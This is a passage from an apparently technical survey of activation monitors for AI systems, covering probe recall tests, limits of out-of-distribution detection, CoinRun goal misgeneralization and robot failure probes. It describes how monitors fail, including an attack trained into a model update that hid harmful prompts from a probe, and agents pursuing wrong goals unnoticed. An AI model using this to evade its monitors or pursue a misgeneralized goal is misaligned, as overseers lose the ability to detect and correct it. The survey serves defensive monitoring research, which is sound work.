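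2. **Keep some labelled bad examples.** Harmless inputs can't reveal a loss of recall. Shire and Kim trained an attack into a model update that hid one category of harmful prompt from the probe, and in three of five attempts neither the ranking check nor the threshold check noticed. A set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts for each category exposed all three. These examples have to stay secret, and they cover only known kinds of harm.
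3. **Log enough to explain a change.** For each alarm and a random sample of other inputs, record every layer's score, the combined score, the threshold, the input's length and language, and the versions of the model, system prompt and conversation template. Record what the second check decided.
4. **Test before every change goes live.** Run the stored inputs through the new system after any change to the weights, numerical precision, system prompt or template. Count false positives at the threshold actually in use. At a 5% target, the false positive rate doubled or halved in only 6 of Shire and Kim's 18 cases, compared with 11 at the 1% target, so a result at one threshold may not hold at another.
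5. **Repair the part that failed.** For a probe, reset the threshold if only the false positive rate has moved, and retrain if recall is still too low afterwards. For an anomaly detector, check the model's behavior on the trusted inputs, then refit both the description of normal and the threshold after every update to the model.
6. **Investigate changes in the live alarm rate.** With a million independent inputs a day and a 1% alarm rate, chance alone would rarely move the daily count more than 200 from 10,000. A larger change might come from new users, a software error or an attack, so find the cause before changing the threshold.
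7. **Add new inputs only after review.** When harmless inputs of a new kind keep raising alarms, check how the model behaved on a sample and add those it handled correctly. Don't add inputs automatically just because they raised no alarm, since the monitor may have missed something. In the example of a million inputs, 55 of the dangerous ones raised no alarm, and a random sample of 10,000 unflagged inputs would contain about one of them at most times, or none.

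## New content that produces familiar activations

If a dangerous input and an ordinary one produce the same activations at the monitored layer, they get the same anomaly score, and no threshold can separate them. This is the main way a layer monitor fails under semantic shift. Training does little to make a network represent differences that didn't matter for the training task, so an input with new content can produce familiar activations. The monitor can also make the opposite error and flag a harmless input because its activations are very unusual.

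### Why a network can miss what is new

Li and colleagues argue that a better distance formula cannot fix this weakness in detectors built on classifiers. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for telling its own classes apart.
2. The classifier therefore has no need for features that distinguish those classes from everything else.
3. A new object that happens to share the features the classifier does use can produce activations like those of a familiar class.
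4. A detector that works from activations measures how far they are from familiar ones. Whether the input came from a different distribution is another question.
5. Even when the activations do contain the difference, it may lie along only a few directions, and the reference data don't show which ones.

Their example is a classifier that distinguishes trucks from cars. It never needed to learn a feature that sets dogs apart from both, so it may confidently label a dog a truck.

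Li and colleagues show that OOD detection with such classifiers can fail, but their argument doesn't establish their stronger conclusion that the approach is "fundamentally flawed". Networks often learn more than their task requires, and the same detectors work well on some shifts, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of photos.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a stronger result for an idealized classifier whose training images all come from one domain, such as microscope slides of tissue. The features that mark an image as a tissue slide are the same for every class, so they don't help predict the label. If training keeps only the information needed to predict the label, the activations contain no information about the domain. The classifier could then mistake an image from a different domain for one of its tissue types. Real networks don't discard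 information this completely, and the paper's experiments don't measure the lost information directly.

A linear model in Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), *Beyond the Class Subspace*, shows how the loss comes about. Suppose each input is

x = y·a + s

where y is the label (+1 or −1), a is the direction in which the two classes differ, and s is variation unrelated to the label. The network computes an activation z = Ax and predicts y from it, and training penalizes large weights. Any part of A that responds to directions other than a adds to the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best solution leaves it out. Now take a new input that differs from a familiar one by δ, at right angles to a. Its activation is

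A(x + δ) = Ax + Aδ = Ax

which is exactly the familiar input's activation, however large δ is.

The 2026 paper also measured how close real image classifiers come to this, using the effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i. If k directions share the variance equally, the effective rank is k. On six of eight single-domain datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of classes. A network trained on six types of colon tissue had activations of 2,048 numbers, with an effective rank of only about 5.

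In 38 of 40 tests, new images still deviated more than familiar ones outside the main class directions. But these deviations were tiny and may have little effect on a Mahalanobis score computed with regularization.

### Dogs among the cats

Li and colleagues produced this failure in a small image classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which reached 95% accuracy. Cats were the only animals in the training data, so any feature that separates animals from vehicles was enough to identify them. When the researchers showed the network dogs, the dogs' activations overlapped almost entirely with the cats' in a two-dimensional projection. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

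Using the network's confidence instead would not solve this problem, because that confidence is based on the same activations. In a similar test, a classifier of automobiles and trucks labeled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it labeled real trucks.

To measure the overlap in larger models, the researchers took four image networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of OOD images. For each pair of network and OOD set, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate familiar penultimate activations from OOD ones, and tested it on held-out activations. The oracle learned from labelled examples of both groups, whereas a real detector would not have the OOD examples. They reasoned that if the oracle makes mistakes, no detector that uses those activations could avoid them. On the harder datasets, the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly.

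This limit is approximate because the oracle is a linear classifier. If familiar activations formed a ring around the new ones, separating the two groups would require a curved boundary. The oracle is still a useful check and is easy to run on any layer for which a developer has examples of a shift.

### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues use the oracle to separate two sources of error. The first is indistinguishable features, where the activations of familiar and new inputs overlap. They measure this as 1 minus the oracle's AUROC. The second is irrelevant features, where the activations contain the difference but the score also counts many directions unrelated to it. They measure this by how much Mahalanobis distance improves when they keep only the principal components that best detect a given OOD dataset.

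Suppose Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.75 on all directions and 0.86 on the selected ones, and the oracle reaches 0.92. The total shortfall of 0.25 then divides as follows:

| Source of error | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable features | 1 − 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Irrelevant features | 0.86 − 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Other weaknesses of the score | 0.92 − 0.86 | 0.06 |

Li and colleagues measured the effect of irrelevant features by selecting components, which produced an average gain of more than 10 percentage points. For the two vision transformers, this selection closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. The relative Mahalanobis score, which uses only reference data, gave those models little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD, a hard set of new object classes.

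In one transformer, the 32 components selected using ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but significantly worsened detection of textures and of plant and animal photos.

More reference data doesn't change the network, so it cannot reduce the error from indistinguishable features. It can reduce part of the error from irrelevant features, because better variance estimates stop some directions from getting far too much weight, but it cannot show which directions an unknown shift will affect.

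The reason is that the best possible OOD score is a ratio, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains:

s(x) = p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

Here p_id(x) is the probability density of an input under the familiar distribution, and p_ood(x) is its density under the new one. Reference data provide information only about p_id. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0 and new inputs one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Even if p_id is known exactly, using it to rank inputs means ranking them by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.855. Ranking inputs by their value, so that only high ones count as anomalous, gives 0.921, but a developer would have to know that the new inputs lie on that side.

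A more accurate description of normal activations can make detection worse. Li and colleagues fitted the usual Mahalanobis model to a network's ImageNet activations, then gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how the activations vary. As they did this, the model fitted the ImageNet activations less and less well but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD.

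Unsupervised scores also miss information that text classifiers' activations contain. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) trained classifiers on newsgroup posts after removing one group, such as the one about Mac hardware. On the Mac posts, every unsupervised detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of those posts scored 0.882, using measurements of how a post's activation changed when parts of the network were switched off. Across 19 tests on text, documents and images, such classifiers scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no unsupervised detector matched them.

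A test like this requires removing the "new" class from both the model's training data and the reference set. In an earlier test, Balachandran treated office memos as new although they were in both the training data and the reference set. The detector scored 0.326, well below chance. It scored 0.911 after the model was retrained without memos.

### Broader pretraining

One reply to Li and colleagues is to start from a network trained on a wide range of data, so that it represents more than the current task needs. Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. For each of eight single-domain datasets, they held back some classes as new content and also tested images from different domains. The table gives the share of familiar images that a Mahalanobis detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images.

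| Network | Images from other domains | New classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, not fine-tuned | 1.1% | 81.2% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned with a teacher | 21.5% | 64.2% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned with a teacher | 13.9% | 59.1% |

DINOv2 without fine-tuning almost never confused a satellite image with a tissue slide, but it was poor at recognizing a new type of tissue, presumably because its training had never required it to distinguish tissue types. Fine-tuning made it better at recognizing new classes but much worse at recognizing other domains. As training continued, the effective rank fell and false alarms generally rose.

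The "teacher" in the table is a partial remedy. During fine-tuning, an extra output learns to predict the part of the original DINOv2 activation that does not distinguish the training classes. This helps the network keep information about general appearance, and developers discard the extra output afterwards. The method helped ResNet-50 far more than DINOv2, whose teacher was the same model before fine-tuning. Even the method with the best result for new classes in the table would flag 59% of familiar images, and the paper calls this problem "largely unsolved".

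Another option is to keep the original network and run it beside the fine-tuned one. Yang and colleagues (2025) first used nearest neighbors in DINOv2's activations to reject images from other domains, then scored the rest with the fine-tuned network. With a nearest-neighbor score on ResNet-50, the false alarm rate for other domains fell from 25.8% to 2.5%, while the rate for new classes barely changed, from 64.4% to 64.3%. Because the first check reads a separate network, it can show that an image is unusual but not how the monitored network will handle it.

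### Larger and more accurate models

Larger models learn more features, and detection tends to improve with size, but only slowly on hard cases. Li and colleagues compared 12 models of different sizes. Even with the largest, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, indistinguishable features caused an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best available detectors also performed well below the oracle, so irrelevant features were still a problem.

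Some of the apparent benefit of larger training sets comes from overlap between the training and test images. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that some models use for pretraining. Li and colleagues found that those models were much better than others at detecting ImageNet-OOD, although accuracy on the original classes was almost the same. Developers can't count on pretraining data to include the new content a model will receive after deployment.

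A network's accuracy is not a reliable substitute for testing the detector. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026, *One Model, Many Behaviors*) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard version's 76.2%, then declined slightly among more accurate versions. Some of the training methods that raised accuracy also compressed the activations, so those from familiar and new images overlapped more.

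### Training on sample outliers

Developers can also show the network unfamiliar content during training. In outlier exposure, they train it to give equal probability to every class on a set of sample outliers. Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, using a separate collection of photos as the outliers. It improved detection on most datasets with new content, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from those photos. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on shifted images of familiar classes, such as blurred or noisy photos. This is a serious drawback for a safeguard against bad behavior, because the network makes more mistakes on inputs it could otherwise have handled.

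A related method adds an "other" class to the classifier. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as "other", but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The method therefore depends on knowing roughly what new content to expect. A developer who knows this could instead train a supervised probe on examples of that content and leave the monitored network unchanged.

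### Reading earlier layers

The oracle experiments used penultimate activations. A difference that has disappeared by that layer may still be present earlier in the network, so the experiments' estimates of indistinguishable features do not limit what a detector could do using earlier layers.

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found evidence of this in image classifiers. They attached a linear classifier to each layer of a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. By layer 7, the linear classifiers reached at least 98% of the network's final accuracy. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, mostly compressed the activations until the activations varied in about as many directions as there were classes.

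The researchers then trained linear classifiers on the same layers to distinguish ten CIFAR-100 classes that the network had never seen. In most experiments, accuracy peaked just before the tunnel and fell within it. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels, which suggests that a network with three classes, like the one that confused dogs with cats, might lose such distinctions at an especially early layer.

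These classifiers show that earlier layers contain more information about new content, which would reduce the error from indistinguishable features. But the classifiers had labelled examples of the new classes. An unsupervised score at the same layer would still be affected by irrelevant features, and there may be more of them, since early activations also vary with lighting, texture and position. This may be one reason early layers have done poorly on unfamiliar objects in many comparisons.

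A network can also lose useful information in its last step. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose that small weights in a trained classifier suppress features that would help separate known classes from unknown ones. Their detector combines features from before and after this suppression, and both improved detection.

### Unusual activations with correct behavior

A detector can also fail by noticing too much. The ideal score p_ood(x)/p_id(x) contains neither the correct answer nor the model's answer, so even a perfect OOD detector would not be a detector of mistakes. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right:

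D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. A monitor for errors should flag everything outside D_f. Retraining the model changes D_f, and therefore which alarms are correct, even if the training distribution stays the same.

When an image belongs to a class that a classifier wasn't trained on, none of the classifier's possible answers is right, so any alarm on that image is justified. Chatbots and agents may handle a new kind of request or situation perfectly well, so an alarm may be unnecessary.

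In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) measured the conflict between the two goals in medical images. They trained classifiers on skin photos without rulers and breast ultrasound scans without written annotations, then tested them on images that contained these marks, which are irrelevant to the diagnosis. The table compares the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and the classifier's highest class probability, first for detecting the marked images and then for detecting wrong diagnoses.

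| Images and network | Marked images, Mahalanobis | Marked images, probability | Wrong diagnoses, Mahalanobis | Wrong diagnoses, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 0.769 | 0.493 | 0.621 | 0.640 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 0.725 | 0.519 | 0.578 | 0.620 |
| Breast, ResNet-18 | 0.771 | 0.558 | 0.527 | 0.663 |
| Breast, VGG16 | 0.725 | 0.524 | 0.522 | 0.624 |

Mahalanobis distance was much better at detecting the marks but worse at predicting errors. On the breast scans, its error predictions were close to chance. These results come from an early layer, where such marks are easiest to detect, but Anthony and Kamnitsas report the same pattern at every layer they tried. When they used Mahalanobis distance to reject images, the remaining diagnoses were sometimes less accurate than those for the full set.

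The researchers edited the marks out of all 478 marked images, ran the classifiers again, and found that some diagnoses were correct only when the mark was present. Filtering by class probability increased the share of such diagnoses among the marked images it accepted. An evaluation that counted only errors would include these cases as successes, although the model might fail once marks stopped coinciding with the right answer. An alarm on an unusual input can therefore be useful even when the model's answer is right.

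### Monitoring for errors instead

Detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images is a different goal from detecting a classifier's errors, so a developer should choose a monitor by testing it against the failures that matter. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 combinations of network and OOD dataset, and the rankings changed when they counted the classifier's errors instead of OOD images. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the training activations and flags anything outside them. It caught the largest share of errors, but its lead did not show in the OOD results.

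Their CIFAR-10 network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and such images can greatly enlarge the boxes. They found that removing misclassified images from the reference sets raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were real errors stayed at about 68%.

Another approach uses separate scores for unusual inputs and likely errors. Anthony and Kamnitsas accepted an image only if it passed both the Mahalanobis and probability thresholds. This gave the most trustworthy set of diagnoses but rejected more images. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested the same idea on standard image datasets. Adding an out-of-distribution score to class probability helped much more when new images looked very different from the familiar ones than when they looked similar, where it helped only slightly.

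A monitor can also check for the features that a correct answer depends on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor for aircraft that rejects a prediction if the network's activations lack the meaningful features its output normally relies on, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident. This could catch new content that gives the network no relevant features to use. It might not catch goal misgeneralization, because an agent like the one in CoinRun can rely on the wrong features, and those features can all be present.

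## Tests on game and robot policies

CoinRun allows a direct test of whether a layer monitor detects a misgeneralized goal, because moving the coin reliably produces the failure. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran this test with an agent that could ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. Using their activation detector to decide when to ask did no better than asking at random. Monitors for robot policies have had more success, but they detect failure at a task rather than pursuit of the wrong goal.

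### An agent that can ask for help

Trinh and colleagues trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the far right, and a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. They ran the first agent on 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved. At each timestep, a rule determined whether the agent used its own action or requested help and used the expert's action.

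The researchers compared four kinds of rule:

- Action uncertainty, where the agent asks if it has no clear favorite among its possible actions. They tried five measures, including the entropy of the action probabilities and the probability of the likeliest action.
- Deep SVDD on the raw game image.
- Deep SVDD on the agent's penultimate activations.
- Random asking, with a fixed probability at every step.

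An agent that gets more help generally collects more coins, so the researchers compared the rules at equal rates of asking. They took thresholds from the agent's scores on ordinary levels, such as the 20th percentile of confidence, below which the agent would ask for help. With action uncertainty, the agent asked at very nearly 20% of steps when the coin was moved, which suggests that the move hardly changed its overall confidence.

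The agent collected more coins when it asked for help based on action uncertainty than it did alone, even when it rarely asked, and the five measures performed about equally well. But it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin, and seldom when it came across the coin in the middle of a level.

Deep SVDD on raw images barely improved on action uncertainty, perhaps because the coin takes up few pixels. Deep SVDD on activations was clearly better, but asking at random did about as well and also beat action uncertainty by a wide margin. Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between the activation detector's requests and the appearance of a misplaced coin.

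Asking the expert for help at random probably works because it spreads requests over the whole level, so the expert can steer the agent before it passes the coin. An agent that asks at 10% of steps has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of asking at least once in the 20 steps before it reaches the coin. The activation detector also spread its requests over the level, which may be the whole reason it beat action uncertainty. If the test had compared the activation detector only with an agent acting alone, it would have looked like a working detector.

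The number of coins collected is also a poor measure of the agent's goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a similar agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels in which the coin had been moved, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that chose at random among three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%, because many coins lie on the way to the wall. The researchers suggest that the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

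### Helpers trained on the test levels

To see how much better an asking rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two helper policies on levels with moved coins. At each step, a helper chose between the agent's action and the expert's. One helper received the raw image, and the other received the agent's features. Developers couldn't normally train such helpers, because they wouldn't have the shifted levels in advance.

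| Helper's input | Share of steps with help, coin present | Share of steps with help, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both helpers collected far more coins than any of the earlier rules, and more than the expert playing alone. The helper with the raw image consistently asked when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. The helper with the agent's features tended to ask near ledges, where the agent had to decide whether to jump and how far. Moved coins are often on ledges, so this strategy worked well without detecting the coin.

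Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin at all. They suggest that PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, fails to capture parts of the world not immediately relevant to reward.

### Whether the agent represents the coin

The helpers' behavior is only indirect evidence for this conclusion. Training rewarded the second helper for collecting coins, and asking near ledges already achieved that, so using a faint coin signal may have added little reward. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to tell from the penultimate activations whether a coin is on screen.

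The helper asked less than half as often when a coin was present. If the agent's features contained nothing related to the coin, it should have asked equally often with and without one. The features may contain a weak coin signal, or scenes with coins may differ in other ways, such as the number of ledges, so the rates of asking don't settle the question either.

Other evidence, such as the critic's unchanged estimates in Langosco and colleagues' study, suggests that late layers carry little information about the coin. But Trinh and colleagues tested only the penultimate layer, and an earlier layer may still carry that information.

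In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found such a layer in another CoinRun agent, which they also trained with PPO. The network had five convolutional layers, which process the image in small patches. In the third, they found separate directions in activation space for coins, enemies and buzzsaws. Later layers seemed to mix objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

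The network also used some of these directions. When Hilton and colleagues edited the weights to remove the buzzsaw direction, the share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other abilities did not measurably change. They did not try removing the coin direction, but it usually raised the network's estimate of future reward.

This agent also runs past the coin when someone moves it, so a middle layer can contain a coin signal even though the agent doesn't pursue the coin. But the signal may depend on the coin's usual surroundings. In one case, the network detected a coin where there was only a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall. The same kind of analysis, applied to levels with moved coins from a slightly different version of the game, found features that mixed coins with buzzsaws or colored ground.

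Evidence from a maze game is stronger because researchers tested the network on shifted inputs. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes ignored it and went to that corner.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese's location. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. The researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from another maze. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, the agent's most likely action at a key junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the network still represented the cheese's location when it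 was outside its usual corner, and this affected the agent's choices even though the agent did not always go to the cheese.

A detector at this layer might flag misplaced cheese if it kept the position of each activation. In training mazes, the cheese-tracking channels should vary little outside the usual corner, so a strong response elsewhere would have a high Mahalanobis distance. Averaging each channel over the grid would hide the change in position.

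Raising an alarm in time would be harder in CoinRun. The agent always appears in the center of the image, and ordinary levels end when it reaches the coin, so the training images for Hilton and colleagues' network never had a coin in the left half. A coin there would be very unusual, but it would appear only after the agent had passed it. To raise an alarm earlier, a detector would have to flag a coin without the usual wall beside it, which is a subtler difference.

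Neither interpretability study tested an anomaly detector. The researchers found the relevant channels and directions by looking for recognizable objects. An unsupervised score would be computed without that guidance, and the signal would have to stand out from thousands of unrelated activations. In the maze network, this layer has 32,768 activations. The evidence still weakens Trinh and colleagues' broader conclusion. Their results suggest that the penultimate layer contains little usable information about the coin, but don't show that the whole network lacks it.

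### A wider benchmark for asking

The same four researchers later built a benchmark for deciding when to hand control to an expert. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. This time, asking had a cost. At each step where the expert acts, the score is

r = R − αR̄

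where R is the reward for that step, R̄ is roughly the expert's average reward per step, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the price of help. Suppose an expert normally earns 10 points in 50 steps, so R̄ is 0.2. With α = 0.5, an agent that earns 10 points with 20 steps of help scores 10 − 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8. Danesh and colleagues combined results over several values of α.

Random asking again performed surprisingly well, and no method was best in more than three environments. Simple measures of action confidence significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. The researchers used Deep SVDD with its default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap. In one grid maze with lava, Deep SVDD came close to the best possible result when it used both the agent's hidden features and its action probabilities.

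Danesh and colleagues also trained helpers on the test environments, as in the CoinRun study. In 15 of the 19 environments, helpers that received raw observations did better than those that received only the agent's hidden features or action outputs. They conclude, more cautiously than the earlier paper, that an agent trained only to act alone may not acquire useful uncertainty information that is easy to extract.

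The benchmark's CoinRun test levels are harder than its training levels, but the coin isn't moved, so the results mostly concern lost competence. The method for choosing thresholds without the test environment also mostly concerns lost competence. The researchers trained a weaker copy of the agent to simulate a struggling one and used the original as the expert. In ordinary CoinRun levels, this simulation could produce a rule for requesting help when the agent lacks skill, but not one that detects a wrong goal, because the original agent has the same wrong goal and still collects every coin it reaches.

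### Robot policies that lose competence

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested whether the activations of one such model, OpenVLA, change shortly before a failure. They used five simulated tasks, with 20 attempts per task in each condition. When they covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, the success rate fell from 57% to 17%.

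The researchers trained a linear probe on single-step activations to recognize the period just before a failure. Unlike the detectors in the CoinRun study, this probe is supervised. The researchers tested how well it ranked the last 15 steps before a failure above earlier steps in the same failed episodes. Its AUROC was 0.952 at layer 8, 0.801 at layer 10 and 0.972 at layer 16. A comparison score based on how much the robot's actions varied under small changes to the image had an AUROC of 0.496, about chance.

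The 0.972 result probably overstates how well the probe would work on new episodes. The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have learned details specific to those episodes. It may also have learned to recognize late stages of a task, since the steps before a failure usually come later than the comparison steps. Mahato and Ren present the result as evidence that the two groups of steps can be separated in hindsight. They tested only three of the model's 32 layers.

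The same layer-16 probe, without retraining, scored 0.689 on episodes in which the camera image shifted position. This suggests the probe had learned more than the appearance of the black rectangle, but it might still have been detecting poor image quality in general. A third change, to the image's colors, caused no failures in 100 episodes, so it could not test the probe.

The probe also raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode with unaltered images. Some of these may have been justified, because OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 such episodes in the main test. But the researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for individual steps, and a long episode has many steps whose scores could exceed it. They counted the warnings on the same runs they had used to set the threshold, so the rate on new runs is unknown.

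A threshold for whole episodes would control this better. *SAFE* (2025) describes a threshold that changes during an episode and is set from the scores of successful runs. At a target false alarm rate of 5%, at least 95% of new successful runs should stay below the threshold from start to finish. This guarantee requires new runs to be similar to those used to set the threshold, so it may not hold for an unfamiliar task.

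Robot studies have also tested detectors that treat novelty as failure. In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on 600 simulated runs of a robot policy, half of them failures. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing failed from successful runs. The last column gives the average for tasks left out of detector training.

| Detector | Input | Trained on failures | All tasks | Left-out tasks |
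|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty score | Images | No | 0.881 | 0.667 |
| Novelty score | Activations | No | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| Action uncertainty | Actions | No | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| Supervised detector | Activations | Yes | 0.930 | 0.896 |

The two novelty scores performed much worse on left-out tasks, presumably because successful runs of a new task also look unusual. The *SAFE* study found a similar decline with Mahalanobis distance on final-layer activations. Across four combinations of robot policy and benchmark, the average AUROC for Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.803 on familiar tasks to 0.675 on unfamiliar ones, while a supervised detector's fell only from 0.814 to 0.780. On one benchmark, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.884 to 0.528.

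Bhardwaj and colleagues' own method doesn't need examples of failure. They train a linear probe on successful demonstrations to estimate how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. For a run at step t, the score is

s = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

where μ is the average length of a successful demonstration. If demonstrations average 200 steps, a quarter of the task should remain at step 150. A probe estimate of 0.6 gives a score of 0.35, which means the robot is well behind schedule. This method reached an AUROC of 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones.

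### Why these failures say little about wrong goals

The OpenVLA results are evidence about lost competence. The researchers counted an episode as a failure if the robot did not complete its task. They set the time of failure at the first sign of a dropped object, a wrong object or stalled progress, or at the end of the episode if there was none. Their software labels stalled progress "goal_drift", but it means only that the robot failed to move at least a small distance closer to its target over 25 steps. Picking up the wrong object could reflect a wrong goal or a mistake caused by the blocked image, and the study doesn't report separate results for it.

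An agent with a wrong goal may show none of these signs. A progress probe trained on ordinary levels would probably show the CoinRun agent making normal progress, at least until the agent reached the wall and the level failed to end. Detectors of hesitation or clumsy movement would have the same problem.

To show that an agent has a wrong goal, researchers need to measure what it achieves as well as what it fails to achieve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their agents on both the true goal and the proxy goal, and checked that the agents still performed well on non-distinguishing levels. An agent with a low true score and a high proxy score is competently pursuing the wrong goal, while an agent that has lost competence should score poorly on both.

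In a robot version of this test, researchers might train a policy to fetch a mug that always stands on a red mat, then move the mug off the mat. If the robot reached smoothly for the mat, they could test whether an activation monitor distinguished those runs from runs in which the robot reached for the mug. They would also need runs with harmless changes, such as a new tablecloth, to check that the monitor was not just detecting novelty.

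Brown and Young study wrong goals by trying to predict an agent's behavior in new environments from how it was trained, without reading its activations. They tested over 100 training procedures in more than 250 environments each. Such predictions could help developers decide which situations to include in a monitor's tests.

### Responding to an alarm

After an alarm, a robot can stop, backtrack or ask for help. Stopping is often a good response when the robot has lost competence, but it leaves the task unfinished and can be dangerous partway through. Mahato and Ren note that repeating an action, sending a dummy action or ending the episode doesn't diagnose the problem. They suggest passing control to a separately tested stopping policy or asking a supervisor for help.

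Asking for help works only if the alarm comes early enough for help to change the outcome. In CoinRun, the uncertainty alarms came mostly at the wall, after the agent had already missed the coin. With an alarm that late, an agent outside a game might already have done something irreversible.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a theoretical account of when asking can prevent such harm. Its results assume that if an action is safe in one state, it is probably also safe in similar states. The agent compares its current state sₜ with the set X of states in which it has already asked for help, using the distance to the nearest one:

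min over s in X of ‖sₜ − s‖

If this distance is large, the state is unfamiliar and old advice may not apply. The states can be any suitable numerical description of the agent's situation, so they could in principle be activations. But if the activations contain no information about the coin, a scene with a misplaced coin could be at distance zero from an ordinary one, and the agent would then reuse the advice to keep running right.

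The helper also has to pursue the intended goal. Trinh and colleagues' expert did, because they had trained it on levels with moved coins. An expert trained only on ordinary levels might have sent the agent straight to the wall. In *When to ASK* (2026), an uncertain agent consults a pretrained language model instead of an expert. The language model's general knowledge might help in situations the agent has never encountered, but an agent that confidently pursues the wrong goal may never consult it.

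Asking for help has drawbacks even when help is available. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns or teach operators to ignore alerts. Trinh and colleagues' agent asked for one action at a time, which would be tiresome for a human supervisor. They suggest studying longer handovers, and Danesh and colleagues' benchmark lets a method decide when the agent should take back control.

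Another option is to ask a person about the goal instead of the next action. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without rewards. Their algorithm then produced two possible goals that both fit the original training: getting the coin and going right. A person could choose the correct goal by comparing an image of success for each. After further training toward the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. When nobody chose and the agent pursued both goals, it collected the coin in 65.42% of levels.

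This approach requires very little human effort, but the agent needs experience of the new situation and more training before it can act on the person's choice. That choice helps only if the intended goal is one of the options. The algorithm is proprietary, and the researchers tested it only on CoinRun.

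## Detecting when a language model switches to a faulty rule

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output when the model produced it by a different internal process from the one it uses on trusted inputs. It does not judge whether an input is strange or a task is going badly. Most tests of the method use language models trained to switch between a correct rule and a faulty one.

### The diamond in the vault

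Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows when people can't trust its output.

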